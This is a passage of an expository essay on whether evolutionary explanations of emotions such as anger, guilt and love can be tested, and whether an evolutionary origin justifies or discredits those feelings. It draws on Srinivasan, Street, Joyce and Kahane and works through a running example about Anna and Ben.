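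A reply on the same site, *Is evolutionary psychology impossible*, uses one of Smith's examples to argue against this conclusion. Smith accepts that the blink reflex evolved to protect the eye, partly because birds and all groups of mammals have it. This is an argument from homology, which is similarity inherited from a common ancestor. Researchers can make the same argument about some psychological traits, such as maternal care. The reply admits that evolutionary psychologists probably make too little use of such comparisons.

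Homology can't help with abilities that only humans have. For these, the reply recommends asking which explanation best accounts for all the evidence, and expresses hope that genetics will eventually contribute. Rare mutations in a gene called FOXP2 disrupt language, and stretches of DNA that regulate this gene evolved unusually fast in the human lineage. But the gene has other effects, so language may not be the reason those stretches evolved so fast. Researchers are much further from having such evidence about guilt.

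Costello and colleagues add that if claims about the distant past were untestable, cosmology and palaeontology would be impossible too. The comparison is slightly hasty, because astronomers can observe light that left its source billions of years ago and palaeontologists have bones, but emotions don't fossilise. Costello and colleagues call the present human mind a "living fossil", which is reasonable only if we can already tell which parts of it are old.

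Nettle and Scott-Phillips offer a better but narrower defence. They say that evolutionary psychologists are mainly trying to find out how the mind works now, and use ideas about ancestral problems to decide what to look for. This approach can succeed even if those ideas are wrong. The bargaining theory led researchers to test whether people are less angry when the offender gained a lot, and the result would stand even if anger had evolved for something else. The defence therefore supports the research on anger but doesn't establish what anger evolved for.

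The matching problem is worse for some emotions than for others. Chimpanzee mothers sometimes carry dead infants, so comparisons between species could at least support an old link between grief and attachment. It is harder to know where to find an animal version of guilt over a broken promise. In *The matching problem for evolutionary psychiatry*, Maung applies Smith's argument to mental disorders. Psychiatrists may explain a disorder as an evolved mechanism that fails, that doesn't suit modern conditions, or that still does what it evolved to do. Hagen's theory of depression is of the third kind. But even if withdrawal gets a new mother more help today, it could have evolved to make people rest when they were ill.

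### Learned concepts or evolved functions?

All seven explanations assume that emotions such as anger and shame are real divisions of the mind. Lisa Feldman Barrett disagrees. She thinks the brain constructs emotions by using learned concepts to interpret what is happening in the body, so a pounding heart may become anger in one situation and fear in another. If she is right, there may be no single mechanism of shame whose evolution needs explaining, even though the brain that constructs shame certainly evolved.

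In *Adaptationism Carves Emotions at Their Functional Joints*, Sznycer, Cosmides and Tooby (2017) argue that emotions are distinguished by the problem each one evolved to solve. They were answering the psychologist Agnes Moors, who doubted that "emotion" is a useful scientific category, but their argument also bears on Barrett's view. They agree with the sceptics that everyday words are a poor guide to which emotions are distinct. English speakers use "fear" for both a nearby predator and a threatened friendship. A person facing a predator needs an escape route, while a person losing a friend needs to pay attention to the friend and be more helpful. If these situations change how the mind works in different ways, Sznycer and colleagues would count two emotions.

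This helps to answer the objection that no face, bodily reaction or behaviour always goes with anger. Someone bargaining for better treatment might scowl at a weak opponent but keep a straight face in front of a dangerous one. Sznycer and colleagues expect the underlying rules to be universal, not the behaviour. But an emotion with no fixed expression, behaviour or feeling is hard to identify. They count feeling ill as an emotion because it coordinates the body's response to infection. They even count coma, which involves no feeling. With a definition this broad, they could be right about how evolution organised the mind while Barrett is right about much of what people ordinarily call emotions.

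Languages that divide up feelings differently could help test the two views. O'Connor notes that cultural differences have confused debates about how to define guilt and shame. Suppose a language has one word for both. If its speakers still make amends when they have hurt someone, and hide when others might think less of them, these patterns don't depend on separate concepts of guilt and shame. If the speakers instead mix the two reactions, and begin to separate them after learning a language with two words, that would favour Barrett.

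### What the models can do

A model can refute a plausible explanation even when it can't establish a true one. O'Connor's example is John Maynard Smith's 1964 work. Two years earlier, the zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards had argued that animals breed less when food is scarce, for the good of their group. His argument is plausible because a group that eats all its food will starve, but within each group, the animals that breed less leave fewer young than those that don't.

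A simplified calculation shows how serious this difficulty is. Suppose that pairs of animals found new groups at random, and that a share r of the founders are restrained. If either founder is unrestrained, restraint dies out in that group before its members leave to found new ones. If both are restrained, the group manages its food well and sends out 1 + k times as many young as other groups do. The share of restrained animals in the next generation is then

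r²(1 + k)/(1 + kr²).

This exceeds r only if r is greater than 1/k. If restraint doubles a group's output, k is 1 and restraint can never spread. If restraint multiplies output by five, k is 4, and more than a quarter of the animals must be restrained before it spreads. With four founders in each group instead of two, that threshold rises to about 87 per cent.

The calculation shows that a benefit to the group isn't enough for restraint to evolve, and that the result depends heavily on the number of founders. It doesn't rule out selection between groups. Restraint of this kind should be more common in species whose groups start with very few animals, so biologists can look for it there.

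Costello and colleagues want evolutionary psychologists to build more formal models, because researchers can read the same verbal theory in different ways. Anger would be a good emotion to model first. The bargaining theory describes an angry person and an offender, but not what happens when two people both feel entitled to more than half. As in the cake game, a population might settle into a lasting mixture of greedy and modest people. Unlike the verbal theory, a model that added differences in strength could predict how much equally strong people should differ in temper.

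## Whether an evolutionary origin justifies a feeling or discredits it

Even if researchers established that anger evolved for bargaining, that alone would not show whether a particular person's anger is justified. For example, Anna is angry at Ben because he promised to drive her to a job interview this morning and then stayed in bed. She might say that anger is natural, so she has every right to it. Ben might say that she is only angry because angry people had more descendants. Both would need further premises to get from the origin of anger to a judgment about hers.

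Four judgements about the anger are easy to run together. It may have an evolved cause. It may be fitting, which requires that Ben really did wrong her. It may be useful to her now. And she may endorse it once she has calmed down and thought it over. Any one of these can be true while the other three are false:

| The only true judgement | How this could happen |
|---|---|
| The anger has an evolved cause | Anna inherited a temper that helped her ancestors. But Ben had a crash on the way, her shouting ends the friendship, and she wishes she had kept quiet. |
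| It is fitting | Ben couldn't be bothered to get up. But Anna's anger ruins her interview, and she believes on reflection that people should never get angry. |
| It is useful | Ben never promised anything, but her anger alarms him so much that he drives her everywhere for a month. She is ashamed of getting her way like this. |
| She endorses it | Anna's family taught her never to excuse a late friend, and she still agrees. But Ben had a crash, and her anger ends the friendship. |

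The last three rows assume that people learn to get angry over broken promises and that selection did not favour this anger. If selection did favour it, Ben's conduct and the results of shouting at him would be no better or worse.

### What makes anger fitting

Srinivasan (2018) argues in *The Aptness of Anger* that anger, unlike disappointment, presents its object as a moral violation. If Ben doesn't come and Anna is disappointed, she wishes he had come, but if she is angry, she feels that he ought to have. Her anger is therefore apt, Srinivasan's word for fitting, only if he did something wrong. If Anna had good reason to think he had promised to come, but he hadn't, her anger would be excusable but not apt, and she would be unlikely to keep defending it once she found out.

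Srinivasan adds that Anna's anger is apt only if she knows about the wrong, is angry because of it, and is angry in proportion to it. Someone who gets angry at everything a friend does is not aptly angry even when the friend lies, because the lie is not the reason for the anger. Lifelong fury at a friend for pretending to like a meal is out of proportion.

Srinivasan requires that a person's own reason for getting angry match the fact that justifies the anger. *Oppositional Anger* (Fakhoury 2021) rejects this requirement, but anger with an evolved cause can still meet it. Selection may explain why broken promises make people angry at all, but Anna is still angry about Ben's broken promise. She would fail the requirement if she had been looking for an excuse to shout at him and would have found another had he kept his promise.

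Anna can't tell from her anger alone whether Ben did wrong. Bertram (2019), in *Haters gonna hate*, points out we need an independent theory of morality to judge whether anger is apt. If Anna and Ben disagree about whether a sleepy "sure, I'll drive you" counts as a promise, the strength of her feelings won't settle the disagreement.

In 2000, the philosophers Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson warned against another confusion. As Yao explains, they separated whether an emotion is fitting, meaning accurate about its object, from whether it is morally right to feel it. Arguing that an emotion must be inaccurate because it would be wrong to feel it is what they call the moralistic fallacy. Suppose Ben's father dies the day after the missed interview. It may be cruel of Anna to be angry with Ben that week, but her anger still fits, because the death doesn't change what he did the day before.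 Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Rational Sentimentalism*, a review of a later book by D'Arms and Jacobson, gives the example of a sexist joke that is funny, although there are moral reasons not to be amused.

### Anger that fits and does harm

Srinivasan's main concern is anger that makes things worse. Her example is a 1965 debate at the Cambridge Union, where the writer James Baldwin spoke about what white Americans had done to black Americans. His opponent, William F. Buckley Jr., granted much of this but asked what good came of dwelling on it, and warned that black anger would meet with white violence. Srinivasan accepts for the sake of argument that anger usually backfires, but denies that this makes it inapt. An unfaithful lover who says "don't be angry, it will only make me cheat more" has switched from whether the anger is apt to whether it is useful, and has given the other person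 a second reason to be angry.

It is less obvious why apt anger would be worth having if it does harm. Srinivasan compares it to the appreciation of beauty. She thinks something is missing in a person who holds all the correct moral beliefs and does everything morality requires but feels nothing about injustice. A sceptic could answer that only actions matter, and she replies that the same scepticism would also deny the value of beauty and knowledge. Her reply shows how much the sceptic would have to give up, but it doesn't show that the missing feeling is anger rather than sorrow.

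She also does not conclude that people should always get angry when anger is apt. Victims of injustice may have to choose between responding aptly to their situation and improving it, and she calls this choice a further, "affective" injustice. In an interview, *The Aptness of Anger* (Srinivasan and Law, 2025), she stresses that plenty of anger is not apt. For example, people with real economic troubles may direct their anger at migrants who did not cause those troubles.

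The stakes are lower for Anna, and her anger might even help. Paytas (2022) notes that an outburst at a loved one who has betrayed us may help that person understand the harm and begin a reconciliation, though anger can also impair our decisions.

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum argues that anger is never apt because it involves a wish for payback. Srinivasan replies that someone angry at a friend may only want the friend to recognise the pain they caused. Evolutionary research on the bargaining theory supports Srinivasan, since a sincere apology usually ends anger. What tends to satisfy angry people is evidence of what they want, but it doesn't show whether they are right to want it.

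### From past success to present rights

Anna can infer "I have a right to be angry" from "anger evolved" only if she assumes that what helped her ancestors reproduce also helps her, and that she has a right to whatever helps her. Both assumptions are doubtful. Anger may have worked in a small band because an offender had to go on living with the person he had offended, but Ben can block Anna's number. Anna also might not want more children, even if a temper still led to having them.

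The fact that a feeling evolved does not give anyone the right to act on it, because a strategy can succeed by exploiting others. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, imagines that humans had evolved to be more like lions. Men would often feel that they had to kill another man's children, and the mothers would not hold it against them for long. Even if this feeling had evolved as a successful strategy, it would not make the killing permissible.

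The bargaining theory of anger has a milder problem of the same kind. If stronger people expect better treatment, a strong man may complain about a friend whose behaviour would satisfy Anna, and the friend may well start doing him more favours. But being strong doesn't entitle him to more favours than Anna. If the theory is right, selection adjusted anger to what people could get, which may differ a good deal from what they deserved.

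### A policy that pays

A better argument for anger is based on the overall effects of having a temper, rather than on our ancestors or a single outburst. As with the stolen briefcase, a temper can benefit its owner if it deters enough people. Suppose Anna's friends break 10 promises a year if she never gets angry, and she loses 5 units each time. If they know she has a temper, they break only 4, but she gets angry each time and loses another 4 units in bad feeling and wasted time. Her temper then reduces her yearly loss from 50 units to 36.

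With figures like these, Anna could reasonably stay quick-tempered and not try to train herself out of it. Whether a particular outburst is also reasonable is harder to say. Her temper won't deter her friends if they notice that she never gets angry, so in one sense the policy requires some outbursts. But suppose Ben is emigrating tomorrow and nobody else will hear about the lift. Shouting at him would lose her 4 units and deter no one. If she can let it go without changing her habits or her reputation, the policy explains why she feels like shouting but gives her no reason to do it, though few people's tempers are flexible enough to make the exception.

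Comparing a temper only with silence may also overstate its value. Suppose Anna instead told her friends calmly that they had let her down, and stopped relying on anyone who did it twice. If they then broke 5 promises a year and she lost 1 unit in each conversation, she would lose 30 units in all, compared with 36 with a temper.

Anna would have to learn these figures by watching her own friends, because evolutionary theory doesn't supply them. Her ancestors' success is at most a reason not to assume that a temper is useless. Even a policy that benefits her may be unfair. If her friends dread a scene and so give her lifts she has no claim to, her temper is useful, but her anger still doesn't fit.

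### The argument that evolution explains feelings away

Ben's remark about angry ancestors is the beginning of a debunking argument, which aims to show that a belief or feeling loses its standing because what produced it doesn't track the truth. In *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, the philosopher Guy Kahane (2011) sets out the general form. Applied to Anna, it runs:

1. Anna believes that Ben wronged her because broken promises make her angry, and natural selection explains why they do.
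2. Natural selection does not track moral truth.
3. Therefore Anna is not justified in believing that Ben wronged her.

The conclusion is that her belief is unjustified, not that it is false. A stopped clock may happen to show the right time, but we shouldn't rely on it.

The second premise needs its own defence, because it doesn't follow from the first. Natural selection presumably also explains why people can count, and counting helped our ancestors because they got the number of lions right. Richard Joyce argues in *The Evolution of Morality* (2006) that moral beliefs are different. We have to mention lions to explain why people can see them, but biologists can explain the human moral sense without assuming that any act was ever really right or wrong. They can explain anger, for example, by mentioning only cheats, victims and lost favours.

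Kahane points out that debunkers also assume, often without noticing, that moral truth is independent of our attitudes. If wrongness ultimately depends on what people care about, there is no separate truth that natural selection could have caused us to miss.

Street turns this assumption into a dilemma for realists, who believe in such independent truths. She thinks selection encouraged certain judgements, such as that deliberate harm is a reason to shun or punish whoever did it. If selection had nothing to do with moral truth, realists must concede that our values could be right only by luck, just as a boat left to the wind and tides could reach Bermuda only by luck. Careful reflection wouldn't solve the problem, because people can test their values only against other values, which selection also influenced.

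Realists could say instead that selection favoured ancestors who recognised moral truths. Street replies that this is a scientific hypothesis, and that a simpler one explains more. The judgement that harm calls for punishment would have helped our ancestors whether or not it was true, because it linked a situation to a useful response, much as a reflex pulls a hand off a hot surface.

Joyce thinks moral claims are about independent truths, so he concludes that they are unjustified, though he suggests that people might keep using them as a helpful fiction. Street instead finds it implausible that most of our values are mistaken, so she concludes that realism is false. On her view, Anna's anger could be justified if it fits with the other things she would value on reflection.

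Kahane doubts that anyone can use evolutionary debunking arguments selectively. The economist's view that revenge over the coat is a mistake, for example, assumes that a person's own future welfare matters, and selection explains that conviction at least as easily as it explains anger. Someone who dismisses revenge because it evolved but still trusts self-interest is applying the argument only to values they already disliked.

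Kahane thinks that weak evidence about what anger evolved for does not protect it from debunking, because if anger spread as a by-product or by chance, its origin had even less to do with moral truth. But the debunking argument does assume that people have an inborn tendency to judge as they do. *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* questions this assumption and the evolutionary hypotheses that Street and Joyce rely on. If children learn from their parents that promises are binding, a debunker would need a new premise about culture and would have to show that parents are no better than natural selection at finding moral truth.

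The argument that an evolutionary origin discredits a feeling applies to some emotions more than others. It applies most strongly to guilt and moral anger, because both present someone as having done wrong. It does little to discredit fear, since a lion is dangerous whatever anyone thinks about morality, and selection favoured people who noticed the danger. Jealousy is a mixed case because it involves both a factual question, whether a partner is seeing someone else, and a moral judgment that the partner had no right to. Shame can be accurate about how the neighbours will react even if their standards are absurd. Grief is fitting if the mourner has lost someone they loved.

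### Whether the origin matters

Critics often accuse debunkers of the genetic fallacy, the mistake of rejecting a belief because of where it came from. The complaint would be fair if Ben were trying to prove that he had done nothing wrong, but a belief's origin matters to whether it is justified. If Anna believed Ben was in Paris only because she had drawn the word "Paris" from a hat, she should drop the belief when she remembered this, unless she had other evidence.

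Anna has more to go on than her anger. Ben's text message shows that he promised to come, but not that breaking a promise is wrong. To show that it is wrong, she could say that she turned down another lift because of his promise, and that he would object if someone did the same to him. A determined debunker will answer that evolution also shaped her respect for these reasons. But that objection applies to all moral judgement, so it makes her anger no more suspect than her other moral responses.

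Another reply is that selection favoured accurate anger. *Evolutionary debunking arguments, commonsense and scepticism* discusses the argument by the philosophers Paul Griffiths and John Wilkins that tracking fitness and tracking truth are compatible. Anger that arose at random would drive away good friends and let bad ones go unchallenged. The experiments with the pay phone and the spoiled lunch also suggest that anger responds to how little an offender cares.

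Suppose that when friends let Anna down, they have been careless one time in five. She gets angry in 80 per cent of the careless cases and 10 per cent of the innocent ones. Out of 100 disappointments, she is angry about 16 careless acts and 8 innocent ones. When she is angry, the chance that the friend was careless rises from 20 per cent to 67 per cent, so her anger is useful evidence, even though the friend is innocent in a third of these cases.

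In this example, her anger detects that Ben gave her interview little weight. Whether he should have given it more is a separate question. Similarly, the strong man may accurately detect that his friends fall short of his demands, but those demands may be unfair.

Some philosophers think selection could have helped with this step too. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that a tracking relation between moral attitudes and moral facts is less implausible than most people have assumed, and that the three main objections to it fail. *Human altruism, evolution and moral philosophy* compares moral beliefs with mathematical ones. An explanation of why a competent mathematician believes a theorem would be incomplete if it left out their grasp of the reasons for it. Likewise, if there are moral reasons and people sometimes recognise them, a purely causal explanation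 of Anna's belief is incomplete. Scepticism then doesn't follow directly from an evolutionary explanation. But the argument depends on there being moral reasons to recognise, so it won't persuade someone who already doubts that there are moral truths.

### Hungry or wronged?

Anna skipped breakfast, and this much more ordinary cause might discredit her anger. *Generalized Hangriness*, a 2025 LessWrong post by John Wentworth, extends the idea of being "hangry", or angry because of hunger, to other emotions.

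Wentworth treats emotions as claims that can be true or false. Anger at someone who keeps texting during working hours amounts to the claim that they are being inconsiderate, which is false if they couldn't have known Wentworth was busy. But a false claim can still carry information about something else. After three hours with badly documented software, Wentworth may be exaggerating its faults, and the strength of the anger may be a sign that Wentworth needs a nap. Wentworth therefore recommends setting the claim aside for a moment and asking what is causing the emotion.

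Hunger is a better reason for doubt than evolution because it varies while Ben's behaviour stays the same. Suppose that when Anna is hungry, she gets angry at 90 per cent of careless acts and 40 per cent of innocent ones. In 100 disappointments, she then gets angry 50 times, but only 18 of those times at careless acts, so her anger is right 36 per cent of the time instead of 67. This gives her a reason to trust it less before lunch. Her evolutionary history is the same before and after lunch, so it can't help her decide when to distrust her anger.

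Several readers objected to the idea that emotions make claims. One argued that a cry of "Argh!" is neither true nor false, and that only a statement about the anger, such as what caused it, can be mistaken. Another pointed out that emotions are probably much older than language. A third replied that a parent who sees a giant spider land on their child may expect harm without putting it into words, and that this expectation can be wrong. This reply seems right, and it brings Wentworth's view close to the philosophers' idea of fittingness. Srinivasan likewise thinks that anger can be an evaluation of a situation without being a judgement or a belief.

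One reader complained that Wentworth was mainly trying to correct unpleasant feelings, although pleasant ones mislead people too. The reader doubted that many rationalists would give up happiness because it was "wrong". Another replied that people should give up some pleasant feelings, such as love for an abusive person. The philosopher Robert Solomon takes a position between them in *Philosophy and the Emotions* (Hatzimoysis, 2003). He quotes Nietzsche's remark that a false judgement may still promote life, and says that falseness is only sometimes an objection to an emotion. For instance, an unrealistic hope may help a patient through a hard treatment even though it remains inaccurate.

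The most serious objection is that people could use the idea to silence each other. "You're just hangry" is an easy way to end an argument, and one reader noted that most people would find it sexist to blame someone's bad mood on their period. Srinivasan describes how a bigot who says that a woman is angry only because she is shrill puts a cause in place of the woman's reason, so no one asks whether she was wronged. Ben's remark about angry ancestors treats Anna the same way.

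Wentworth suggests eating something and seeing whether the anger remains, so that wrongly blaming hunger delays the conversation by only about 20 minutes. Nobody can similarly remove the influence of natural selection to see whether a feeling remains. Even for hunger, the test doesn't show whether the anger was justified. If Anna feels better after a sandwich, hunger was probably making her angrier, but she may still have a fair complaint about Ben staying in bed. One reader advised people who avoid conflict to notice what upsets them when they are hungry, because the same things may bother them at other times without their realising it.

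Wentworth presents this attitude to emotions as more or less standard among rationalists. Some rationalists disagreed, and one had not found it more common among them than in similar groups.

### Loving someone after learning the theory

In Frank's theory, love works as a commitment because people in love stop comparing their partner with the alternatives. But someone who learns from the theory that love evolved to keep couples together may start to ask whether staying together is still worthwhile, which is the calculation that love is supposed to prevent.

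The worry is easy to exaggerate. People who learn why humans fear heights still feel sick on a cliff edge. Love doesn't depend on a belief about its own origin, so learning the theory doesn't overturn a belief that the love was based on, as discovering that a partner had lied about being single would. Evolutionary causes are not motives, so a lover who accepts the theory can still care about the partner for the partner's own sake.

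Still, feelings respond to beliefs. One of Wentworth's readers described a loop in which emotions colour people's beliefs about the world, and those beliefs then change their emotions. Someone who wrongly takes the theory to mean "our love is really a bargain" may start to notice every unreturned favour and grow resentful, which could end the relationship.

Joint plans could still be worthwhile if love weakened somewhat. The couple considering a move to another city needed their relationship to last more than four years on average to justify it. Reading about Frank's theory would have to raise their yearly chance of breaking up from one in ten to more than one in four to make the move a bad idea.

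Knowing the theory might weaken threats more than it weakens love. If Ben sees anger as a bargaining tool, he may suspect Anna of faking it, and she may be tempted to. A couple who both know the theory have less reason to be suspicious, because it implies that sincere love is the useful kind. But they can't produce such love by reminding themselves that it is useful, and staying only because commitment benefits them brings back the problem that love was supposed to solve.

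People can also decide what to do about a feeling once they know where it came from. Street emphasises that we can notice a tendency in ourselves, step back from it and refuse to go along with it. A man who learns that jealousy may have evolved for guarding a partner might decide to stop checking his wife's phone. His best reason would be that she hates it, and he had that reason before he learned how jealousy may have evolved.

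How often the theory changes what people feel is an empirical question. The trial that described depression as a signal is little help in the case of love, because most people want to get rid of depression. Researchers could instead give some couples an evolutionary account of love and others an equally long account of something unrelated, then follow them for several years and record how satisfied they are, how much attention they pay to alternative partners and whether they stay together.
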